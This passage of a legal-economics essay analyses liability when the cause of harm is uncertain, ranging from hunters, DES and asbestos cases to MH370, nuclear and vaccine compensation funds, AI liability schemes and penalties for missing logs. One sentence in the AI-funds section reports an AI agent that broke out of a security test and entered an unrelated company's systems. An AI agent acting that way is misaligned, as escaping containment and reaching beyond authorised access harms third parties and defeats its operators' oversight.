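This is no coincidence. Let *a* be the chance of an ambiguous accident that the party caused, *b* the chance of an ambiguous accident that nature caused, and *k* the chance of an accident that is clearly the party's. The expected payment is

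1,000 × [(a + b) × a/(a + b) + k] = 1,000 × (a + k)

Nature's accidents drop out, and what remains is exactly the harm that the party causes.

The threshold rule can make the party too cautious or not cautious enough. If its expected liability is 350, it will give up an activity worth 320 that costs others only 300. If its expected liability is 240, it will go ahead with an activity worth 260 that costs others 300. Moving the threshold from 50 percent does not solve the problem, because parties can still fall consistently above or below the new level.

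A party that never pays for accidents that aren't clearly its own also has too little incentive to take precautions. Suppose it could cut its risk from 30 to 28 percent, reducing expected harm by 20. If four-fifths of its accidents are clearly its own, the precaution saves it only 16 in expected damages. It will therefore refuse to spend 18 on the precaution, even though that is less than the harm prevented.

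The threshold can also reward a small improvement far too much and a large one not at all. Suppose a factory's pollution causes 110 cases of a disease in a district that would otherwise have 100, and nobody can tell the cases apart. The probability that the factory caused any given case is 52 percent, so it pays for all 210. If it cleans up just enough to cause 90 cases, the probability falls to 47 percent, and it pays for none and has no financial reason to prevent the remaining 90.

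Shavell considered whether a court could do better by choosing, for each type of activity, whether to make the party pay for ambiguous accidents. To choose well, the court would need to know how much these activities are worth to the people who carry them out. Even the best choice would charge some of these people too much or too little.

### When one side knows what happened

Proportional liability is most attractive when nobody knows the cause. *All-or-Nothing, or Something* (Pelled, 2021) shows that its advantage is less certain when one party knows the disputed fact. In one example, a court can misjudge a driver's speed by up to 10 miles an hour in either direction. Under the threshold rule, a driver who slows from 60 to 59 cuts her chance of having to pay by five percentage points. Under proportional liability, each mile an hour changes her expected share of the loss by about half as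 much on average. This weaker incentive to slow down helps if drivers are too cautious for fear of a mistaken verdict, but does harm if they are driving too fast.

Pelled prefers the threshold rule when both parties know the truth and the court does not. The honest party can usually tell a more convincing story, and it gains more from this when the winner gets everything than when damages are divided by probability.

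Disasters often fall between these cases, because the operator knows more than the victims but not everything. A company that knows its tank exploded through its own fault would gladly pay 40 percent of the damage instead of all of it. Courts should therefore not let a party use missing evidence to reduce what it owes. The law on evidential damage, meaning harm to someone's ability to prove a case, offers a way to prevent this.

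### Hunters and drug companies

Oliphant's *Causation in Cases of Evidential Uncertainty* (2016) compares how courts in several countries have relaxed the ordinary rule. He thinks the case for relaxing it depends on whether it is certain that someone's wrongdoing injured the claimant, and whether it is certain that the defendant's wrongdoing injured someone.

In the California case *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards another man, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him. Each had a 50 percent chance of being responsible, which falls just short of the threshold. Under that rule, the second hunter's carelessness would have left the victim unable to recover anything from either man. The court instead shifted the burden of proof, making each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could show that the shot was not his.

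Under the American Law Institute's summary of the modern rule, the claimant must sue all the possible culprits and show that each acted wrongly and put her at risk. She must also show that at least one of them injured her, and that nobody could reasonably expect her to prove which. If one of the hunters had fired with proper care, she could not use the rule. German law has a similar provision. The two careless laboratories imagined earlier would fit it well.

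Suing everyone is impractical when there are dozens of possible culprits. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), also from California, the claimant blamed her illness on DES, a drug her mother had taken while pregnant. Many companies had made it, and she couldn't identify which one had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue manufacturers that together held a substantial share of the market. Each had to pay a part of her damages equal to its market share, unless it could show it had not made the pills.

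The advantage of this rule is that, over many cases, each company pays about as much as the harm it caused. Suppose the drug injures 100 women, each of whom loses 1,000, and one company made 30 percent of the pills. That company probably injured about 30 of the women, causing losses of 30,000. If it pays 300 to each of the 100 women, it also pays 30,000 in total, though most of the money goes to women whom other companies injured.

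Dividing damages by market share works only if all the companies' products were equally dangerous, so that each company's market share matches its share of the risk. Asbestos would not meet this condition so easily, because blue and brown asbestos are more dangerous than white.

Oliphant finds it odd that American courts are stricter with the hunters than with the drug companies. He thinks the companies should face at least as much liability, because every sizeable company almost certainly injured someone, while one of the hunters injured nobody. But full liability could make one surviving company pay for an entire industry, a much heavier burden than paying for one other hunter. Dividing damages by market share is a reasonable compromise when many companies are missing.

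### Asbestos in England

English judges developed a different exception, mainly for mesothelioma, a fatal cancer almost always caused by breathing asbestos. It typically appears at least 30 years after exposure. Many victims had worked for several employers who exposed them to asbestos, and doctors cannot tell which employer's fibres caused the cancer.

The exception began with the case that prompted Lord Salmon's examples, in which a brick kiln worker developed a skin disease. His employer had not provided showers, so he cycled home covered in dust. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the lack of showers had materially increased the risk of the disease, meaning by more than a trivial amount. In 1988, the Lords refused to apply the same reasoning to a premature baby who had gone blind. Doctors had negligently given him too much oxygen, but his blindness had four other possible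 causes, none of them anybody's fault.

In *Fairchild* (2002) the Lords applied the exception to mesothelioma. Every employer who had wrongly exposed a victim to asbestos was liable if the exposure had materially increased the risk. Lord Bingham relied on a narrow set of facts: all the employers had broken their duty, asbestos at work was the only realistic cause, and medical science could not identify whose asbestos it was. He admitted that an employer might pay for a disease it had not caused, but thought leaving the victim with nothing would be a greater injustice.

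*Barker* (2006) concerned a man who had also breathed asbestos while working for himself, without taking reasonable care. The Lords allowed his widow's claim but made each employer pay only in proportion to its contribution to the risk, a rule known as proportional liability. Many of the old employers had gone out of business, so victims could not recover those employers' shares of the damages.

Parliament reversed this part of the decision the same year. Under the Compensation Act 2006, any employer liable for a victim's mesothelioma must pay the full damages, although it can try to recover shares from the others. The Act did not cover other diseases.

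*Sienkiewicz* tested how widely the combination applied. Enid Costello died of mesothelioma in 2006, aged 74. She had worked for 18 years at a factory where her employer wrongly exposed her to small amounts of asbestos. Everyone also breathes a little asbestos in the open air. The trial judge estimated that the factory had raised her risk from 24 to 28.39 cases per million, an increase of 18 percent. He dismissed the claim because the factory had not doubled her risk.

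His figures imply a probability of causation of 4.39/28.39, or about 15 percent. If her damages were £200,000, her family would receive nothing under the threshold rule and about £31,000 under the *Barker* rule. The UK Supreme Court unanimously upheld the family's right to full damages. Lady Hale acknowledged that a defendant who probably had not caused the disease would have to pay for all of it, but she saw no way to avoid this without overturning *Fairchild*, and she expected Parliament to restore the *Fairchild* rule if the judges overturned it.

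Lord Phillips asked why the courts could use exposure to divide the damages but not to decide who was liable, and answered that the figures were too unreliable. Researchers had studied mostly people with heavy exposure and extended the results to people with very little. Scientists had also abandoned the theory that a single fibre causes the disease, so early and late exposures might work together. These are good reasons to distrust an estimate of 15 percent, but they don't justify treating it as 100 percent. Victims receive full payment because Parliament chose to protect them.

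The judges did not want to extend the exception any further. Lord Brown warned that the law "tampers with the 'but for' test of causation at its peril". In *Barker*, Lord Hoffmann had said that the exception would not cover lung cancer that either asbestos or smoking might have caused, because it applies only when the possible causes work in the same way. English courts have also refused to compensate patients for losing a less-than-even chance of recovery. In the United States, 20 states allowed such claims and 10 rejected them, according to a 2008 count cited by Oliphant.

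The most important limit for disasters comes from Lord Rodger's opinion in *Fairchild*. He explained the exception as a response to gaps in scientific knowledge, where the claimant has proved everything anyone could prove. On that reasoning, the exception would not help people who lack proof because a fire destroyed the evidence or an official took away the files.

### A single catastrophe

Proportional liability works best for harms that happen often. A drug company or an asbestos employer faces many claims, and researchers can compare people who were exposed with people who were not. A catastrophe of unknown origin provides neither repeated claims nor a comparison group.

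A court that wanted to make a laboratory pay its share of the cost of COVID-19 would have a single event and a set of disputed likelihood ratios. Two of the estimates mentioned earlier put the chance of a natural origin at 90 percent and 75 percent. Even if the rest of the probability belonged to one laboratory, it would owe 10 percent of the damages on one estimate and 25 percent on the other, or $100 billion and $250 billion on a loss of $1 trillion. Under the threshold rule it would owe nothing on either estimate, so the disagreement would not matter. Under proportional liability each percentage point would change the damages by $10 billion, and both sides would have good reason to spend heavily on experts who could move the estimate.

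The payment would also certainly be wrong. The laboratory caused either all of the pandemic or none of it, so 25 percent would be too much or too little. If *p* is the probability of causation and *L* the loss, the expected size of the error is

- under the threshold rule, when *p* is below one half: p × L
- under proportional liability: p × (1 − p)L + (1 − p) × pL = 2p(1 − p)L

If the probability that a defendant caused the harm is 25 percent, the expected error is 25 percent of the loss under the threshold rule and 37.5 percent under proportional liability. The threshold rule has the smaller average error unless the probability is exactly one half. The largest possible error is smaller under proportional liability, because a guilty party always pays something and an innocent one never pays the full loss.

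Over many accidents, a company's overpayments and underpayments tend to cancel out, but an innocent laboratory that pays $250 billion after a single pandemic will never get the money back through later cases. The argument from incentives still holds, but only if future courts estimate the probabilities correctly on average. A laboratory deciding today how careful to be would then face an expected bill equal to the harm it risks. There is little reason to expect such accuracy when the estimates for one well-studied pandemic vary so widely.

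The strength of the claim also depends on what the other possible causes are. If a virus certainly came from one of two careless laboratories, one of them wronged the victims and both behaved badly, so making them share the loss is fair enough. If it came from either a careless laboratory or an animal market, perhaps nobody the victims could sue harmed them. Oliphant considers the case for liability weakest when the alternative is a natural or innocent cause, and would accept no liability there, or at most proportional liability. For a single catastrophe with disputed probabilities, the better default is no liability for the disaster itself, though regulators could still punish the laboratory for its carelessness.

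### Defendants who cannot pay

A large disaster can cost far more than any defendant owns. Under proportional liability, the victims bear the risk that a defendant is bankrupt. If two careless laboratories each owe half of a loss and one is bankrupt, the victims recover only half. Under full liability, each laboratory is liable for the whole loss, so the solvent one also pays the bankrupt one's share. A compensation fund could cover that share under either rule.

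Bankruptcy also weakens the incentive to be careful, because a company can't lose more than it has. *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability* (Stremitzer and Tabbach, 2014) examines which liability rules are least affected by this. In its model, a single company chooses how much to spend on care. Except under strict liability, courts make the company pay only if it took less care than the law required.

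In an invented example, a precaution costing 2 would cut a company's chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The disaster would do 1,000 of harm, so the precaution prevents 10 of expected harm and the company should take it. The example ignores the small amount by which paying for the precaution reduces the company's assets.

If the company is careless and a disaster happens, the probability that its carelessness was the cause is 50 percent, so proportional liability sets damages at 500. A company with assets of less than 500 would lose everything. A careless company has a 2 percent chance of this loss, so being careful is cheaper if 2 percent of its assets is more than 2, the cost of care. This requires assets of more than 100. The threshold is the same if courts make a careless company pay the full 1,000, since a company that owns 100 cannot pay more than 100 under either rule.

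If courts can always find out whether carelessness caused the disaster, and the company pays only when it did, a careless company has only a 1 percent chance of losing its assets. Being careful is then cheaper only if those assets exceed 200. Strict liability gives the same threshold, because the company must pay for a disaster even if it was careful, and the precaution reduces its chance of paying by only 1 percentage point.

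Stremitzer and Tabbach also allow for courts that demand too much care, perhaps because any disaster looks avoidable afterwards. Suppose a court requires a further precaution that costs 6 and cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. The precaution isn't worth taking, because it prevents only 4 of expected harm. If a careless company has to pay for all the harm, a rich company that takes only the first precaution faces an expected bill of 10, so it will spend the 6 instead. Under proportional liability it would pay only 40 percent of the damages, the probability that omitting the further precaution caused the harm. Its expected bill would then be 4, so it won't take the precaution.

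They prove that proportional liability never does worse than making a careless company pay for all the harm, and sometimes does better. It also does at least as well as strict liability if courts don't set the required level of care too low. They don't compare it with the ordinary threshold rule, because that rule gives poor incentives even when every defendant can pay. Their results assume that courts know how much each level of care reduces the risk, which is more plausible for surgery than for a disaster that has happened once.

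Stremitzer and Tabbach suggest that courts should usually exclude evidence about what caused a particular accident, even if the evidence costs nothing, because knowing the cause can weaken a poor company's incentives. This follows from their model, which includes only the cost of care and the expected harm from one type of accident. It leaves out the value of learning how to prevent the next disaster and of clearing someone who did not cause this one. Those are strong reasons to look for the cause, whatever a court does about damages.

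The model has a more useful result for regulators, who can calculate how much a company must be able to lose before liability will make it careful. In the simplest case, with one precaution to take or skip, the amount is

minimum assets = money saved by being careless / chance of a disaster if careless

In the example, the amount needed is 2 divided by 2 percent, or 100, which is a tenth of the harm. A laboratory that saves $100,000 by skipping filter checks, and so runs a 1 percent chance of a leak, needs only $10 million at stake to be deterred, even if a leak would do billions of dollars of damage. Regulators could require that much capital or insurance. But if the chance of a leak is one in a million, the amount rises to $100 billion. Hardly any laboratory could put up that much, so for the rarest catastrophes regulators have to require the filter checks directly and inspect laboratories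 to make sure they are done.

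## Paying victims without deciding the cause

The threshold rule and proportional liability both require a court to estimate the probability that the defendant caused the harm. Lawmakers can avoid most of that work by deciding before any disaster who will pay. They can make one party strictly liable, or reverse the burden of proof so that the party pays unless it shows it was not at fault. They can also set up a fund to compensate victims, usually with money collected from a whole industry.

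Under all three designs, the victim still has to show that the harm came from the activity the rule covers. That is easy for the family of an airline passenger, but may be very hard for someone who gets cancer twenty years after living near a damaged reactor.

### Flight MH370

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on March 8, 2014, while flying from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people aboard. Some debris later washed ashore in Africa and on islands in the Indian Ocean, but searches of more than 120,000 square kilometres of seabed did not find the main wreckage or the flight recorders (Schuler, 2026, *Ocean Infinity Resumes Search for Missing Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370*).

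The official investigators reported in 2018 that they could not determine the cause. Without the wreckage and recorders, they could not identify a plausible mechanical failure that would explain the flight's path, but they could not rule one out either because of "the same lack of evidence" (report quoted in Malay Mail, 2018). They also could not exclude interference by a third party. Their leader, Kok Soo Chon, said the answer could be conclusive only if someone found the wreckage (Euronews, 2018).

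In an ordinary negligence case the families would have had to prove what the airline did wrong, and they had nothing to prove it with. Green and Pounian, in *Disappearance of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370*, explain why the claim against the airline could go ahead anyway. The Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty on international flights, makes an airline liable for a passenger's death if the accident that caused it happened on board or while the passenger was boarding or leaving. Under the text published by FCDO (2004), Britain's foreign ministry, what the airline can say in its defence depends on the amount:

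- Up to a fixed limit, it must pay even if it did nothing wrong, unless the passenger's own negligence or wrongdoing contributed to the harm.
- Above the limit, it must also pay, unless it proves either that the harm was not due to any wrongful act by itself, its employees or its agents, or that a third party was solely to blame.

The treaty states the limit in special drawing rights, a unit of account that the International Monetary Fund bases on several currencies. The limit was originally 100,000 and was 113,100 when MH370 disappeared, according to The Conversation's *Will Malaysia Airlines be liable for compensation for MH370?* ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024) lists a limit of 151,880 for accidents since December 28, 2024. That amount was worth about $202,500 in October 2024.

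People have suggested that a pilot crashed the plane deliberately, that someone hijacked it, that a missile hit it, or that an electrical fire filled it with smoke. Any of these would count as an accident on board, so the airline owes compensation up to the limit whichever is true. Above the limit, the airline might not be liable if a missile hit the plane, or if a fire broke out despite good maintenance, but it would be liable for a pilot's suicide because the pilot was its employee. The airline would have to prove an innocent explanation, and the evidence is probably at the bottom of the ocean, so an unknown cause counts against it.

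The defence is more useful when people know roughly what happened. In the High Court of Australia's *Evans v Air Canada* (2025), two passengers said that turbulence had injured them on a flight to Sydney. They argued that the airline had given up its defence because its conditions stated that there were "no financial limits" on claims for injury. The court disagreed, so Air Canada can still try to prove that it was not negligent, using evidence from its crew and the aircraft.

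It is fair to make Malaysia Airlines pay for something that a stranger may have done, because the airline took the passengers' money, chose the crew and maintained the aircraft. It could also buy insurance and spread the cost over all its tickets, while the passengers could do very little to protect themselves. These reasons do not justify calling the airline guilty.

An earlier crash shows how much the burden of proof matters. On December 19, 1997, SilkAir flight MI185 dived into an Indonesian river in good weather, killing all 104 people aboard. Indonesian investigators, who had 73 percent of the wreckage, could not determine the cause. American investigators thought a pilot had probably crashed the plane on purpose. The older Warsaw Convention and its 1955 amendment capped the airline's liability unless the families proved wilful misconduct or recklessness.

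Most of the families settled, but relatives of six of the dead sued and lost. In *Clarke Beryl Claire and Others v SilkAir (Singapore) Pte Ltd* (2002), the Singapore Court of Appeal held that they had to show that suicide was more likely than not, rather than just likelier than the airline's explanations. Nobody had proved mechanical failure or a loss of cabin pressure either, but the airline did not need to. The judges also penalised the relatives in costs for refusing an offer at least as good as the judgment. Under the Montreal rules, the same gaps in the evidence would have counted against SilkAir.

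### The awards and the search

In December 2025 a Beijing court ordered Malaysia Airlines and related companies to pay more than 2.9 million yuan, about $410,000, in each of eight cases, according to City News Service's *2.9m Yuan Each for 8 MH370 Victim Families* (2025). The old limit of 113,100 special drawing rights was worth about $151,000 at the October 2024 rate in ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024). Each award was about 2.7 times that limit, so the court evidently did not accept that the airline had cleared itself.

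These families waited more than eleven years, even though nobody had to establish why the plane was lost. Relatives had brought 78 cases since 2016 and settled 47. Another 23 were still pending because the families had not finished, or had not started, the legal procedure for declaring a missing person dead. Under the Convention, families don't have to prove the cause of an accident, but they must still prove the death. The right to sue also ends after two years, so a family that waited for the wreckage to be found before suing would have lost its claim.

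Two families appealed, and a closed hearing began in July 2026. Jiang Hui, whose mother was on the flight, complained that the first court had "merely ruled on the amount of compensation" without establishing the facts or criticising the airline's inaction since 2014, according to The Straits Times' *Flight MH370 families want ‘facts’ as China court hears appeal* (2026). The court could have examined how the airline treated the families and what it did to help find the plane, even though no court could have worked out from the existing evidence why the plane crashed. A rule that only sets a payment gives judges little reason to examine the airline's conduct.

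The relatives had also asked for a fund to pay for searching. Malaysia instead has a contract with the marine robotics company Ocean Infinity, which resumed the search on December 6, 2026 and will search for 60 days in total, as the weather allows. The contract runs until June 30, 2027, and pays the company $70 million if it finds the wreckage and nothing otherwise. Schuler gives the target area as 15,000 square kilometres, while *Malaysia confirms resumption of Ocean Infinity search for MH370* (Gartland, 2026) gives about 7,400. A search can still matter after everyone has been paid, because if the recorders show a fire, other aircraft may have the same fault.

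### Hazardous factories and nuclear plants

India's Supreme Court adopted a stricter rule in *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India* in December 1986, two years after the Bhopal disaster. A factory in Delhi had leaked oleum, a fuming form of sulphuric acid. The court held that a company carrying on a hazardous activity must compensate everyone harmed by an accident in that activity, without exception. Indian courts had previously followed an English rule that let a company avoid liability if it proved that an act of God or of a stranger had caused the leak.

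Removing those exceptions makes the origin of an accident legally irrelevant. A victim has to show only that the gas came from the plant and caused the injury, and the company cannot escape liability by blaming an unknown saboteur. The judges also wanted damages to rise with the size and wealth of the company, to deter large ones. They did not order the factory's owner to pay, but told Delhi's legal aid board to file claims in the lower courts for people who said the gas had harmed them, and told the city's administration to fund those claims. People who cannot afford to sue gain little from a generous rule without such help.

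Nuclear law makes it even easier to identify a defendant. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a plant is strictly liable for a nuclear accident, and victims generally cannot claim against anyone else, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused it. This rule, known as channelling, spares victims from tracing a fault through dozens of contractors. It also reassured suppliers who would otherwise have refused to build reactors. Operators must carry insurance or another form of financial security. In return, the treaties let countries cap what operators owe and excuse operators from liability for accidents caused by war.

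The United States reaches a similar result through insurance. In 2024 operators had to carry $500 million of insurance for each large reactor. If an accident cost more than that, the operators of every such reactor in the country would have to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together came to roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to worry about bad management at other companies' plants. But the total is also a cap, and victims would depend on Congress to cover losses beyond it.

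Channelling does not establish whether radiation caused a particular illness. Most cancers would have happened anyway, so the probability of causation matters again. Some schemes resolve the doubt in the victim's favour. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, cites compensation for radiation exposure, which is paid once officials judge that the exposure is as likely as not to have caused the harm.

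### The American vaccine fund

In 1986 Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. A tax on vaccines funds it, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine protects against, or $2.25 for the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. People who think a covered vaccine injured them must generally claim from the programme before they can sue the manufacturer. They file against the government in a federal court, normally within three years of the first symptom. The injury must have lasted more than six months, required both surgery and a hospital stay, or caused death.

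An official table lists certain injuries and the time within which each must appear. For example, if someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of receiving certain vaccines, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it, unless the government proves another cause. Someone with an unlisted injury must prove that the vaccine caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless or the vaccine defective.

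By 2025 the programme had paid more than $5 billion on about 12,000 claims and had rejected a slightly larger number. According to Hilbert, roughly 60 percent of the awards are settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. The government may settle a doubtful claim because contesting it would cost more, so a settlement is only weak evidence about the cause, and the number of awards is a poor measure of how many people vaccines have injured.

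A fund's rules on proof limit how many victims it pays. Claims over COVID-19 vaccines went to a separate federal programme, which requires strong scientific evidence of causation and allows only a year to file. By 2025 the programme had received about 14,000 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and treatments and had paid a few dozen.

### What these designs give up

Settling vaccine claims without deciding whether the vaccine caused the injury loses little knowledge, because researchers can compare millions of vaccinated people with others and learn more than a judge could from one patient. A single disaster can't be studied this way, and if the only inquiry is the one that decides how much to pay, nobody may ever look for the cause. Aviation avoids this by having safety investigators look for causes separately from the courts. Any scheme that pays victims without determining the cause needs a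 similar body, with its own budget and a duty to publish its findings.

Another drawback is that caps on compensation tend to outlast the reasons for them. According to the High Court of Australia, the Warsaw Convention's limit was worth about $8,300 in 1933 and was meant to help a young airline industry grow. Inflation eroded it, most airlines and governments resisted an increase, and the United States came close to leaving the treaty. The Montreal Convention requires its limits to be reviewed for inflation every five years. The vaccine programme has no such requirement and still pays at most $250,000 for a death, an amount set in 1986 that has since lost about two-thirds of its value.

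A shared fund can also weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose ten companies split a fund's costs equally, and one of them could spend $3 million a year on a precaution that prevents $10 million of expected harm. Its own contribution would fall by only $1 million, so it would not take the precaution. If the fund charged each company for the risk it created, the contribution would fall by $10 million and the company would spend the $3 million. The vaccine tax charges a maker the same rate however safe its product is, so the government has to rely on licensing to keep vaccines safe.

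An insurer has to measure risk to charge for it, and past claims are little help when disasters are rare. A company with a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year has an 82 percent chance of going twenty years without one, and a company ten times safer has a 98 percent chance. The safer company is therefore only 1.2 times as likely to have a clean record, which hardly justifies a lower premium. The insurer would have to inspect both companies to learn which is safer.

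### Funds and insurance for AI

Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, proposes adapting these designs to AI. One company may supply the training data for a system, another train the model, a third adapt it and a fourth offer it to the public, so a victim will struggle to prove what each contributed to the harm. His options include a levy like the vaccine tax, compulsory pooled insurance like that of nuclear operators, and a scheme modeled on the American law on polluted sites, which he describes as making each contributor pay its share unless it can show otherwise. He wants any fund to complement lawsuits over fault, not replace them.

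He also describes a reversed burden of proof. When an AI system causes a foreseeable type of harm, a court would presume that the system was defective. The company would then have to show that it had taken adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This is sensible because the company can examine its model and the victim usually can't. But not every government supports even a limited version of this. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting courts sometimes presume a link between a company's fault and an AI system's output. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

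Hilbert's presumption begins only after the victim has shown that the system caused the harm. A saved conversation may be enough if a medical chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, but causation is much harder to prove for mental illness. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert converts to about 630,000 people. Many of them would have been ill without using a chatbot. If a fund presumed causation and paid each of them $100,000, it would owe $63 billion, more than ten times what the vaccine programme paid in almost four decades. Requiring individual proof instead would leave victims little better off than in court. To draw up something like the vaccine table, officials would need research comparing users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

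Channelling liability to one party requires choosing that party. One operator controls a nuclear plant, but control over an AI system is often divided between the company that trained it and the company that uses it. Hilbert would divide liability according to how much each party's decisions shaped the harm. That may be fair to the companies, but it makes the victim wait while they argue. A better default would make whoever deployed the system pay the victim first, because that party decides what the system may do and is usually easier to find. It could then recover money from the developer if the model caused the harm, much as the Montreal Convention leaves an airline free to pursue others. Many deployers are small, so they would have to carry insurance.

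Compulsory insurance would be harder to provide for AI than for cars. Car accidents are mostly independent of each other, so an insurer with a million policies can predict its yearly losses quite well. If thousands of businesses use the same AI model, one flaw could produce claims from all of them at once. Insurers would probably cap or exclude such losses, leaving the public to bear the worst ones. A flat levy on AI use would be easier to collect, but users would pay as much for a spelling checker as for an agent with access to a bank account.

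The case for a fund is strongest when nobody can identify the system that caused the harm. In Britain, motor insurers jointly pay for a body that compensates people injured by untraced drivers, so someone hit by an unidentified bus need not prove which company owned it. A similar fund could compensate a business attacked by an AI agent of unknown origin, provided the business could show that an agent was responsible. In one case Hilbert describes, an agent broke out of a security test and entered an unrelated company's systems, and investigators recovered about 17,600 of its actions. A victim with records like these could claim against whoever ran the agent. If the records were missing, the fund would pay instead of the operator, so it should charge companies more for agents that are hard to trace.

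## Responding when evidence was lost, withheld or never made

A fund that pays victims when records are missing also helps the operator that failed to keep them. The ordinary burden of proof helps that operator too, because a claimant who cannot show what happened loses. A company that expects to be at fault therefore does better if nobody can find out what happened.

Suppose a company's AI agent harms 100 people a year, each of whom loses $50,000. Another 40 people lose the same amount for other reasons but wrongly blame the agent. Detailed logs would cost $1 million a year and let a court decide every case correctly, so the company would pay $5 million in damages plus the cost of the logs. Without logs, only 10 of the 100 victims can prove their case, and the company pays $500,000. Keeping no logs therefore saves the company $5.5 million a year. Of that, $4.5 million is damages that victims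 would otherwise have received, so the company would still save money by not keeping logs even if they were free.

Now add a fine of $6 million for any year without logs. Going without them costs $6.5 million, against $6 million for keeping them, so the company starts logging. But if inspectors would notice the missing logs only one year in four, the expected fine falls to $1.5 million and the company is better off without logs again. The fine would have to be more than $22 million:

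minimum penalty = (cost of the records + damages avoided by not having them) / chance of having to pay the penalty

Companies have other reasons to keep logs, since engineers need them to fix faults. But an engineer may need a log for only a week, so the company could delete it before a victim finds a lawyer, which may take a year.

### Refusing, destroying and never recording

A party that refuses to hand over a record still has it, so a court can order the party to produce it.

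If a party has destroyed a record, the court can only guess at the contents, partly from the party's reason for destroying it. A company that wipes a server the day after a complaint arrives probably expected the contents to hurt it. A company that deletes all its logs after 30 days to protect its customers' privacy may have had no reason to think anyone would want them. A judge has to ask when the company should have expected a claim, and whether any law required it to keep the logs longer.

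The hardest case is when nobody ever made a record. Most of what happens in any business goes unrecorded, and a court can't fairly punish a company for that unless the company already had a duty to record it. Doctors have such duties. *Liability for Uncertainty* (Porat and Stein, 1997) cites a 1994 case in which Alaska's highest court held that a hospital's careless breach of its duty to retain records justified shifting the burden of proof in a malpractice claim.

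The duty does not have to be about records. In a case that reached the House of Lords in 1909, a man had agreed to take a boat across the Atlantic with a crew, but put nobody on board. The boat sank at night, and no one could say whether it had leaked slowly or a sudden wave had overwhelmed it. The Lords held that he could not rely on the lack of evidence, because he had broken his agreement to provide a crew, who would have been witnesses. An operator who promises that a person will supervise an AI agent, but leaves it running alone, is in much the same position.

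### From disclosure to damages

The mildest remedy is an order to disclose, which gives the court better evidence without punishing anyone who obeys. But it works only if the evidence exists and the claimant knows roughly what to ask for. Judges also have to stop claimants from demanding all of a company's files in the hope of finding something.

An adverse inference is a conclusion a court draws against a party because it destroyed or withheld evidence. The classic example is *Armory v. Delamirie*, an English case from 1722. A goldsmith had wrongly taken a jewel from the claimant's ring, and the jury had to value the jewel without seeing it. The judge told the jurors to "presume the strongest" against the goldsmith, which meant valuing the jewel at the price of the most expensive stone that would fit the ring.

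The inference is partly ordinary reasoning, since a goldsmith who had a £10 stone could have saved himself £90 by producing it, and his failure to do so suggests that it was worth more. The inference can also be a penalty. Porat and Stein report that American courts had not settled whether it should go beyond what the missing evidence makes probable, though one federal appeals court said in 1982 that it served a "prophylactic and punitive purpose". Concealment can be weak evidence of guilt, as with China's secrecy about COVID-19. A judge who treats it as strong evidence in order to deter others should say so, or readers of the judgment will think the court has discovered what happened.

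In *Armory* nobody doubted that the goldsmith had taken the jewel. Some later English courts used the inference to set the amount of damages but refused to use it to prove the wrong itself. After a disaster of unknown origin, victims usually cannot prove the wrong.

Shifting the burden of proof deals with that problem. The party responsible for the missing evidence loses unless it proves its innocence, and the judge doesn't have to infer anything from the gap. In the example, the company without logs would have to pay the 140 claimants a total of $7 million, so it would rather spend $6 million on keeping logs. But 40 of those claimants have no good claim, and making the company pay them would be unfair if it lost its logs in a flood it could not have prevented.

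The last remedy is a separate claim for damages for the lost evidence, which can be brought against people the other remedies don't cover. If a hosting company carelessly deletes another firm's logs, a court hearing the victim's case against that firm can't shift the burden of proof to the host, but the victim could sue the host for ruining the case. In 1997, however, American courts that allowed such claims usually required the claimant to show that the defendant had destroyed the evidence on purpose.

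### Porat and Stein's proposal

Porat and Stein argue that anyone who makes the evidence in a civil case deficient, even if only through negligence, should compensate the person whose claim suffers or, where appropriate, bear the burden of proof. They give two main reasons. First, the victim has lost information she was entitled to, which makes it harder for her to enforce her rights and lowers the settlement she can expect. Second, if people have to pay for losing evidence, they will preserve it whenever that costs less than the harm from losing it.

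Porat and Stein define evidential damage by its effect on what someone can prove. Burning a document does no evidential damage if other evidence establishes the same point, though it may make the case more expensive. Someone can also do evidential damage without destroying anything. Porat and Stein apply this to the two careless hunters discussed earlier, whose victim could not tell which of them had shot him. If the man who missed had not fired, the victim would have known whom to sue. Each hunter therefore either injured him or deprived him of the proof against the one who did, so both should pay. This explains the hunters' liability better than sympathy for the victim does, because it also explains why a careful bystander owes nothing.

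To value the loss, Porat and Stein ask how likely it is that the missing evidence would have supported the claim:

compensation = harm × probability that the missing evidence would have confirmed the claim

In one example, doctors negligently delay an operation, which cuts a patient's chance of recovery from 75 to 25 percent, and he doesn't recover. Out of 100 such patients, 75 would not recover. The delay would be the cause for 50 of them, and the other 25 would not have recovered even with a prompt operation. The chance that the delay harmed this patient is therefore 50 in 75, so he should receive 67 percent of his damages. A court that treated the lost chance of recovery as the harm would award him only 50 percent.

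Proportional liability would give the same 67 percent, but the two approaches differ in who has to pay. Under Porat and Stein's proposal, the doctors pay because their own negligence made the cause impossible to determine. The ordinary rule would still protect a defendant who did nothing to obscure the cause.

This method gives the company with the AI agent a weaker reason to keep logs than shifting the burden of proof does. Ten victims prove their case without logs. Of the other 130 claimants, 90 are genuine victims, so each of the 130 receives 69 percent of $50,000. In total, the company pays $5 million, which equals the harm it causes.

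| Rule if the company has no logs | Yearly cost without logs | Yearly cost with logs |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants must prove their case | $0.5 million | $6 million |
| Claimants must prove their case, and the company always pays a $6 million fine | $6.5 million | $6 million |
| The company pays each claimant according to probability | $5 million | $6 million |
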